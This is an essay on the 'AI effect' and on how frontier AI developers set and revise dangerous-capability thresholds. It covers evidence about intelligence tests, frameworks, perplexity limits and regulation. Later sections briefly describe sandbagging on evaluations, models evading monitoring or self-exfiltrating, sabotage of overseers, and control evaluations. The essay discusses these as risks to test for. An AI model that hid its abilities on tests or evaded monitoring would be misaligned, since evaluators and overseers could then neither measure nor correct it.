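Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler came up with Tesler's theorem, usually quoted as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler wrote in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He meant that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so for them anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

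The misquotation describes a different and fairly innocent habit, which is to stop calling a problem AI once computers can solve it well. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, traces sayings of this type to 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer. Early AI researchers made such good progress on programs for algebra and calculus that the work moved into another branch of computing and was no longer called AI, but nobody had to think less of the programs. Tesler's own version is about people denying that a machine has an ability it has already shown.

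AI historian Pamela McCorduck made the same complaint in *Machines Who Think* (1979). She wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" replied that it wasn't thinking. Writers now call this pattern the AI effect.

Krašovec (2025) argues in *The AI effect today* that people deny a machine is intelligent only after it has succeeded. The paper's explanation is that people experience their own intelligence as awareness, so they find it hard to accept that a machine could have intelligence without awareness. They are sure the machine isn't aware, so they resolve the conflict by denying that it is intelligent.

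The explanation is plausible, but "always" is wrong. Gaut's intention requirement, Bringsjord's refusal to be impressed by an AlphaGo that also played checkers, and Hofstadter's remark about new kinds of beauty all came before the successes they would discount. Krašovec's own working definition of intelligence, the ability to make effective decisions autonomously in response to an environment, came after AlphaGo, and AlphaGo meets it. People can just as easily fit a definition to a result they welcome.

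The best experimental evidence for a defensive reaction comes from Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford, who published five studies with 5,111 participants in 2023. Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*, describes how they went about it:

1. They listed 20 human attributes. Ten were ones they thought AI shared, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love, seemed distinctive to people.
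2. They asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.
3. They gave about 400 people an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and another 400 an article about the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

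Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. In further experiments, the researchers tested whether people were simply treating AI as a person or guessing what answer the experimenters wanted. Just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

The result supports only part of what Tesler said. Santoro and Monin had expected people to downgrade the attributes that AI shared, but participants rated logic and language as essential as before and gave more weight to other attributes. In the AI effect as Tesler and McCorduck described it, people deny that what machines can do counts as intelligence.

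Creativity was not among the 20 attributes, and asking whether an attribute is essential to being human is different from asking whether something is intelligent or creative. The responses were also not necessarily defensive. Someone who has just read about machines may take the question to be what sets people apart from them, and humour is a better answer to that than arithmetic. Millet and colleagues' experiments with labelled artworks are more relevant because their participants rated creativity itself.

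The studies provide even less evidence about experts. As far as the published accounts show, the participants were ordinary readers, and none had stated a criterion beforehand, watched a machine meet it and then had to decide whether to change it. Santoro and Monin also collected their data before ChatGPT was released. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they leave open whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

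Experts might be more defensive than other people because their careers are at stake, or less defensive because they have to publish their reasons. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the British mathematician Kit Yates accepted the proof as the moment when AI overtook people in arguably the hardest mental work there is. Piet Hut admitted that he had been far off about Go, but others rewrote their definitions. Even if Santoro and Monin had tested experts and found them defensive, that would not show that the experts' revisions were wrong, because a person with a bad motive can still find a real flaw in a test.

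### The case that revisions are learning

Nobody ever cared about chess-playing programs only for the chess. People used chess as a proxy for thinking, and a pass on a proxy is evidence only if a system without the ability would probably fail. Probability theory makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{ability}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{no ability}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{ability})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{no ability})}\times\frac{P(\text{ability})}{P(\text{no ability})}$$

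The last fraction is the odds, before anyone sees the result, that the system has the ability, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio. A pass should change people's minds a lot if this ratio is large, and hardly at all if it is close to 1.

Hofstadter claimed that only a generally intelligent program could beat everyone at chess. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone in 1979 thought that a program with general intelligence would do this with probability 0.9, and a program without it with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. If this person had given a new chess machine a 10 percent chance of being generally intelligent, a win would change the odds from 1:9 to 18:9, raising the probability to 67 percent.

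Then the person learns that a fast search with a good formula for scoring positions is enough to win. The probability that a program without general intelligence wins is therefore more like 0.8. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.8, about 1.1, and the same win raises the probability that the machine has general intelligence only from 10 percent to 11.

Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* that people largely abandoned chess as a test once engines could beat masters by "mindlessly" exploring possible moves. This is a legitimate reason to stop using chess as a proxy. They add that the Turing test has also lost its standing, now that language models have effectively passed it.

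Raising the figure from 0.05 to 0.8 requires knowing, from evidence other than the win, that the winning machine lacks general intelligence. There was such evidence for Deep Blue, which could not say what checkmate was. If the only reason for thinking that a system lacks an ability is that it is a machine, the reasoning is circular, and no test could ever count in a machine's favour.

Hofstadter's 1996 revision could also have come much earlier, though the delay doesn't make it wrong. By 1950 Shannon had described the method, a search combined with a formula for scoring positions, and expected it to play a "tolerably good game". His readers couldn't be sure then that the method would one day beat a world champion, but they had reason to put the chance well above 0.05.

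People also often infer too much from a likelihood ratio close to 1. Such a ratio means that Deep Blue's win was almost no evidence for or against general intelligence, not that it was evidence against machine intelligence.

The same score can reasonably mean more for a person than for a program. Pothos and Widdows (2025) point out in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that schools and psychologists came to favor tests with set questions and written answers, and that this preference shaped how people judged and pursued AI. A child has few ways to write a good answer without understanding the subject, but a model trained on billions of written pages may have others. Discounting the model's answer is not a double standard as long as the critic can identify another way to produce it and show that the model could have used it.

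Klowden and Tao think people still differ from AI in being able to explain and defend how they arrived at a proof or an artwork. They ask whether people would have to change the criterion again if AI could do this too. A system might pass a test of this ability without having it, because language models readily give reasons that don't fit their work, as GPT-4 did when asked about the rhymes in its own poem. Someone who wants to keep the test could fix it now by comparing each explanation with a record of what the system did.

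### Four checks

Both accounts are true of some revisions, so the useful thing is a way to tell which is true of a given one. Four checks do most of the work:

1. Did anybody state the reason before a machine succeeded?
2. Does the new criterion apply equally to people?
3. Could some result meet it?
4. Does it predict anything that the old criterion missed?

It matters whether someone, not necessarily the same person, stated the reason before the result, because anyone can find a reason that fits a result they have already seen. A later reason can still be valid, since a success can show people what they had been assuming. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay by a university teacher, gives an example about friendship. A student with close friends online had never thought it important that they would meet if one of them happened to travel nearby. The student noticed this only because of AI companions,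 which can't meet anyone in person. The assumption was real, although nobody had written it down. A late reason like this one needs more support from the other three checks.

Applying a criterion equally to people and AI is stricter than it sounds, because it can count against some people too. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) tries to apply a process criterion this way, illustrating each feature with examples from both. One feature is trial and revision, in which the thinker makes many attempts and the failures shape the result. A painter's discarded studies count, and so does a coding agent that runs its code, reads the errors and edits. Another is that the solver itself must carry earlier work forward, rather than relying on files or notes. Many current agents rely on notes, so they would have trouble meeting this requirement. A person with severe amnesia would too, and the criterion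 treats both the same way.

People more often fail this check by setting a criterion that hardly anyone could meet. McCorduck wrote that machines don't yet think like Einstein, but neither do most people, and nobody questions their humanity because of it.

The third check is whether someone can tell that a result meets the criterion, not only whether a result could meet it in principle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) requires that, for any definition of artificial general intelligence, independent, competent evaluators be able to settle whether a system qualifies, in a way that resists capture by anyone with a stake in the answer. Companies that sell AI have such a stake, as do people whose profession or self-respect depends on the answer being no.

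The last check is whether a change predicts anything new, a test that *Summits and Goalposts* takes from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos and applies to AI. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' paths to explain each new discrepancy, but the additions predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers who believed Newton proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune.

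*Summits and Goalposts* uses this to defend ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 along with a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Models scored about 5 percent at the time. OpenAI's o3 reached about 80 percent in late 2024, and a harder version followed within months. A third version came out in March 2026 with interactive tasks that require exploring and setting goals, and scores fell back to near zero, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43 percent. Chollet kept his definition through all three versions and replaced only the proxy for it, so he was not moving the goalposts. Each version also came with a statement, made before anyone passed it, of which abilities models still lacked.

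#### Harder Erdős problems: a revision that passes

Bloom's list of 68 problems raises the standard, which is often suspicious. But the reason for raising it predates AI, since Erdős had offered larger prizes for the problems he thought harder. Bloom separated out the hard problems only after models had solved some easy ones, but he did so before any model had been tried on the new list.

The criterion applies equally to people, who had all failed to solve these problems too, and Lean checks the solutions, so nobody with a stake decides whether they are correct. AI systems have also met it. Adamczewski and Bloom ran five AI systems with $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent. Two months later, OpenAI's October release solved many of the others, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) by Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test. Epoch AI lists these solutions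 separately because OpenAI did not produce them under the test's conditions.

The list also gives information that the old criterion couldn't. By January several systems could claim to have solved an open Erdős problem, so that claim no longer revealed much about a system. The list's weakness is that it depends on Bloom's judgement, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* acknowledges that the selection is "highly subjective". But anyone can now test that judgement. If Bloom can recognise difficulty, AI should have solved a smaller share of his 68 problems than of the other 584 that were open in August.

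#### Posing a great question: a revision that fails

Häggström reports that the researcher at the gathering gave the reason within a week of the proof. But Häggström found the argument absurd and gave it only one sentence, and the researcher may have held the view for years. Even so, the criterion does badly on the other checks. Almost no mathematician has posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis, yet people don't conclude that the rest are incapable of genuine creativity. A result could meet the criterion in principle, but nobody could tell for decades, because a question earns that standing through the work people later do on it. The remark also contains no prediction about what AI will do next, except that it won't pose such a question.

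Gangloff's version of the same idea, published three months before the Riemann proof, also has no deadline and sets a level that few people reach. It is better because he named the result that would prove him wrong, so others would notice if it happened.

#### Adding intention: a disputed revision

Whether creativity requires intention is harder to settle, because the results of the checks depend on who proposes the condition and what it is for. Gaut's version passes the timing check and Runco's fails, though Runco can use Gaut's reasons.

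The condition applies to people too, since it excludes the visitor who knocks over the paint. In practice, though, people assume that human artists have intentions and require proof only for machines. Kim and Runco's formula builds in this difference by automatically giving AI a zero, so no result could ever meet the condition, though one might under Gaut's version. Pearson and colleagues note that some who deny that current AI is creative, such as the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, allow that a future system might become conscious and so qualify.

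The answer to the last check depends on what one wants to predict. Intention helps to decide whom to praise, blame or pay. Among people, it is also strong evidence that somebody will go on producing original work, which fits Pearson and colleagues' account of why intention came to matter.

Anyone can test an image generator's output without that proxy. Runco's condition would pass the fourth check for machines as well if someone showed that systems with their own purposes keep producing original work in cases where systems without them stop.

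## How to write dangerous-capability tests in advance

Many revisions to the criteria for creativity came from doubts about what goes on inside a machine. Critics said that Deep Blue searched blindly, or that a language model has no intentions. These doubts are no reason to relax a capability threshold, because harm depends on what a system can do. The man in Searle's Chinese Room understands no Chinese, but if his rulebook lets him write out correct instructions for a nerve agent, whoever receives them is as dangerous as if he had understood them.

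One doubt about creativity tests, whether the score shows the ability, also applies to dangerous-capability tests. A model may do well on a biology quiz because the answers were in its training data, and still be no help to anyone in a laboratory. That doubt is a good reason to repair the test.

A bad revision also affects more people when the threshold is for danger. If critics unfairly raise the bar for creativity, a program misses out on praise, but anyone who disagrees can keep using the old bar. When a developer raises a danger threshold, the safeguards attached to the old one lapse for everyone, including people who thought it was right.

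Intentions do matter when the risk is the model's own behavior. A model that could copy itself out of a company's servers is mainly a problem if it tends to do such things. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call these tendencies "propensities". But nobody has to settle whether a model has conscious intentions of the kind Gaut requires of an artist, because a program that reliably sabotages its overseers is dangerous either way.

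### Abilities and outcomes

Most safety frameworks set thresholds for abilities, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, treats this as a compromise between thresholds for training compute and thresholds for risk. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Risk is closest to what people care about, but it is hard to estimate for AI. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data from past flights, whereas any such probability for AI would be mostly guesswork.

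Meta's framework instead lists catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent, describes how an attacker might cause them, and considers whether its model would "uniquely" enable any of these scenarios. This keeps the focus on the harm even when the tests change. But according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Meta looks for outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. This is a problem because once one company has released a model that enables an attack, the next company's model no longer enables it uniquely, even though it is no safer.

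Developers can also define a dangerous capability with a benchmark score, a written description, or both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' frameworks, finds that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, unlike most of the others. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. Outsiders can check a score, but it will stop being informative once models saturate the test. A description still applies after that, though somebody has to judge whether a model fits it. A company can keep the description as its criterion and publish a numerical threshold as the current test, much as Chollet kept his definition of intelligence while replacing the puzzles.

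### New to whom

Several of these descriptions use the word "novel", and as with Boden's two senses of "new", it needs a reference group. Instructions that every specialist knows can be new to a student, and there are far more students than specialists. Microsoft's framework, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, takes both into account. Leaving aside how much help the model has to give, its levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons look like this:

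| Person the model helps | Known threat | Novel threat |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with a PhD-level education | Medium | High, or critical if the threat is highly dangerous |
| Person with, for example, a science education | High | Not specified |
| Low-skilled person | Critical | Not specified |

Researchers can test the column for known threats by giving people a harmless stand-in for the task, letting half of them use the model, and comparing the results. The column for novel threats is much harder to test, because somebody has to know what experts have already tried, and governments keep part of that record secret. An evaluator without access to the secret part could mistake an old military design for a new idea.

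A threshold is therefore easier to apply if it specifies which people and what date count. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies both, defining a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and using 2021 as the baseline.

### Ruling a danger out and showing that it is there

Failing an easy task that any dangerous model could do is evidence that a model isn't dangerous, and completing a hard, realistic task shows that it is. Passing the easy task or failing the hard one is weak evidence either way.

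For years companies relied mostly on easy tasks. Lawrence Chan of METR explained in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that if a model can't do well on a biology quiz, it could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. This reasoning works only while models fail the quiz. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that people can't answer by searching the web, came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75 percent on correcting laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 percent for human experts. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but it means developers can no longer use the test as evidence that the model is safe.

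Developers can then turn to more expensive tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three ways of ruling a danger out:

- **Comparison with an older model.** If the new model is consistently weaker than one that the company has already judged safe, it is probably safe too. This can't clear the strongest model yet.
- **Testing a bottleneck.** Experts name the step that would stop most attackers, such as laboratory skill, and evaluators check whether the model removes it. The conclusion is only as good as the experts' choice of step.
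- **Simulating the threat.** Novices carry out a harmless version of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without. This needs the fewest assumptions but takes the longest, and as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial, stronger models may be out before the results are in.

When none of these can rule out the danger, Chan expects the argument to become that the AI can't do dangerous things "given we're looking at it super hard". Evaluators then have to test the safeguards. In a control evaluation, for example, people play the part of a model trying to defeat the safety measures, and the developer sees whether they succeed.

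### What the tests can miss

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but can never rule out that it has more. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws. With better tools, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A company that released any model scoring below 10 percent would have released this one after the first test.

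Another weakness is that many frameworks assume a weaker "precursor" ability will appear first and give the company time to prepare. But the dangerous ability may arrive before the next scheduled test, or one improvement in training could produce both abilities at once, without warning.

A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers can try to bring out a hidden ability by training the model further on examples of it. That may work for known types of software flaw, but nobody has examples of an attack that people haven't thought of. Evaluators can also set traps in which the model seems able to do harm unseen. A model that tries to do harm has shown its tendencies, but good behaviour may only mean that the model recognised the trap.

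Barnett and Thiergart are right that a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test never proves that it is safe, but some failures are stronger evidence than others. A model that fails after outside specialists have spent months on it with the best tools is more likely to be safe than one that fails after an afternoon of testing. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can, in principle, assess the misuse risk of current models if the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. To assess what a model might do on its own, evaluators would have to be better than the model at finding those abilities.

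### Fixing the decision as well as the test

Since results will often be unclear, a company has to decide in advance how it will respond to them. The Frontier Model Forum left open how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. At a minimum, a rule should state which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has, who scores it, how to count missing answers and which score triggers which safeguard. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71 or 100 percent depending only on the number of attempts.

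The rule also has to cover a model that passes the easy test and fails the hard one. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger safeguards to a model whose dangerous capabilities they could no longer rule out, but another company could have chosen to wait for proof of danger. If the framework makes safeguards the default whenever a model passes the easy test, nobody has to make that choice under pressure before a release.

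### One threshold under two revision rules

Suppose a company sets a threshold for releasing a model. Before release, the model will try to break into 40 test networks built to resemble those of small businesses. If it gets into ten or more, the company will hold it back until filters stop outsiders from using it for break-ins. In the test, the model gets into 12.

Engineers review the model's 12 successes and find that in four of them somebody had left a password in a file. They remove those four, which leaves eight and puts the model below the threshold. Each removal is justified, but nobody has reviewed the 28 failures. In five of those, a tool crashed and the model would have got in with a working tool, so the correct count is 13.

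Nobody here was dishonest, but people look harder for mistakes in a result they don't like, so corrections made after seeing the result tend to favor the outcome they wanted.

Under the first rule, the company may make changes after seeing the results, so it releases the model without filters. Under the second, it may make changes only before seeing the results or with an outside body's approval. The score of 12 stands, and the company holds the model back while the outside body checks all 40 networks and orders a new run. Suppose this takes six weeks and costs the company $30 million, and that releasing a model above the threshold without filters does $2 billion of damage on average.

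| Revision rule | Model really below the threshold | Model really above it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes allowed after results | No cost; the company escapes a false alarm | A miss: $2 billion of damage |
| Changes only beforehand or with outside approval | A false alarm: $30 million | $30 million; no miss unless the outside body errs |

If the company's corrections wrongly clear the model one time in ten, the first rule costs $200 million on average, and the second costs $30 million if the outside body makes no mistakes. If the outside body lets through one in ten of the bad corrections, the second rule costs $50 million, a quarter of the first rule's cost. Even with an outside body that made no mistakes, the first rule would be cheaper if the company were wrong less than 1.5 percent of the time.

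This depends on the size of the harm. With damage of $200 million, the strict rule would be worth its cost only if the company were wrong more than 15 percent of the time. A slow, formal procedure is worth having for catastrophes but would be a nuisance for ordinary faults. The company may prefer the first rule even when that rule is worse overall, because the company saves the $30 million while other people bear most of the damage.

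A company should have to wait for permission to change a dangerous-capability test only if the change makes a threshold harder to reach. If it learns that its evaluators used poor tools, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo, it should be able to test again immediately.

"Beforehand" also needs a definition. Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold before any model had officially crossed it, but the company could already foresee that one would. A stricter rule would apply a loosened threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. Of the four checks for a justified revision, timing is the easiest to build into a procedure like this.

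Almost no outside body yet has the power to approve changes to thresholds. When Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's October assessment, METR had the right to disclose this and to say whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key measurements. The plan does not have them approve changes to thresholds, although people with that access would be well placed to do so.

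### What the law adds

All twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provide for updates, but only nine contain capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. Lawmakers have since started to put some limits on how companies use these frameworks.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish on its website, and follow, a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company therefore can't advertise one threshold and apply another, and when it changes a threshold, it has to change the public framework too. But the developer still chooses the threshold, and this duty doesn't stop it from raising the threshold later. In the invented example, the law would help outsiders notice the new pass mark but wouldn't keep the old one in force.

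The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do. The definitions may also include models' propensities. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached, so when a model reaches the top tier, the company has to add a higher one.

Adding a tier does no harm if the lower tier keeps its safeguards. But on its own, the requirement would also allow a company to replace its old top tier with a higher one. The demand that tiers be measurable is more restrictive, and is hard to meet with a threshold such as Anthropic's, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, which the company has admitted is hard to determine precisely.

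### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Neither law gives rival companies a common threshold. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a way to get one. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over $n$ pieces

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

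$L$ is called the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces each time. Better predictions lower both numbers.

OpenAI published its models' scores for the first time with the essay. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. The scores must be losses, because perplexity can't be lower than 1. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right piece of text rose from about 37 percent to more than 45 percent.

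Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would set "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before each step up. Constantin (2026) also reports this proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

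Loss has advantages as a basis for limits. Developers can measure it before a model is useful enough to take most tests, and nobody has to judge whether an idea is novel. The Frontier Model Forum already recommended perplexity on scientific text as an early indicator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR called loss a natural thing to track and set limits around.

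A measurement still needs a threshold, and Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start to apply. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thought that the November 30 proposal was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is too harsh, since a limit that rises only after a developer has proved its safeguards would constrain the developer. But the wording leaves open who decides that the safeguards are sufficient, so the limit could change whenever a company needed it to.

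Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three objections to using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

Loss reflects only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model gets feedback on its attempts at tasks such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

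Kaplan also thinks that developers could easily get around the limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. He expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

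OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly everything else OpenAI built in that time. The second objection is also strong, because even when nobody is cheating, the score depends on the choice of text and on how a developer splits it into pieces. An outside body could remove those differences by measuring every model on the same hidden text, but it couldn't easily detect a model that its developer had deliberately trained to predict badly.

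Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the danger but harder to measure. Models reach the top scores on tests of general ability, a model that can evade monitoring may hide that ability, and Kinniment and colleagues had already found AI research hard to measure.

Combining the measures would address part of the complaint about gaming. Suppose developers had agreed to stop and run a full assessment when a model reached either GPT-4.5's loss or a capability score of 145. GPT-4.5 would have met the first condition and o3 the second. To avoid an assessment, a company would have to keep its model's loss above the first limit and its capability score below the second. Holding down the score would cost the company more, because customers pay for capability. Using both measures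 would also produce more false alarms, which are tolerable if reaching either limit triggers an assessment but much less so if it triggers a halt.

### The case against fixed thresholds

People who write a threshold early know very little about the danger, as Anthropic found with its 2023 threshold for self-replication. A company that can't correct a mistaken threshold spends its effort on the wrong danger. It also has a reason to make its next threshold vague, or so high that no model will reach it soon.

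The Frontier Model Forum warns that a standard fixed at one date could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while competitors proceed with weaker safeguards, and that companies might be unable to keep to it without common rules. If the careful company falls behind, its safeguards protect fewer people because more people use other companies' models. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

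The usual alternative is to judge each model by how much risk it adds to what already exists. This can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose every developer accepts up to 10 percent more risk than the models already available pose, and ten models in a row each add 9 percent. Nobody breaks the rule, but the risk has grown by a factor of $1.09^{10}$, or about 2.4. A careless company can also raise the baseline for everyone with a single release.

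Ignorance is a good reason to allow corrections, and the second revision rule allows them. It only stops a company from correcting a threshold on its own when the correction would benefit it. The incentive to write vague thresholds is harder to remove, because an outside body would have to approve the first version as well as the changes, and someone would have to compare different companies' wording.

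Competition doesn't require moving the threshold either. The Forum distinguishes the point at which a model has a dangerous ability from the point at which releasing it or training it further is acceptable. A company can fix the first and let the second depend on what its rivals do, as long as it writes down the conditions. Under OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases, for example, the company must confirm that relaxing its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, say publicly that it has relaxed them, and stay more protective than the rival.

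This gives up some protection, because a company under pressure will still release models it would otherwise have held back. But the company would have to say that the model had reached the threshold, and governments and other developers could act on that. The pressure eases only if rivals accept the same limits. The Forum suggests that each developer could promise to be at least as strict as the current industry baseline. That promise would protect less if enough companies loosened their standards, because the baseline would fall for everyone.
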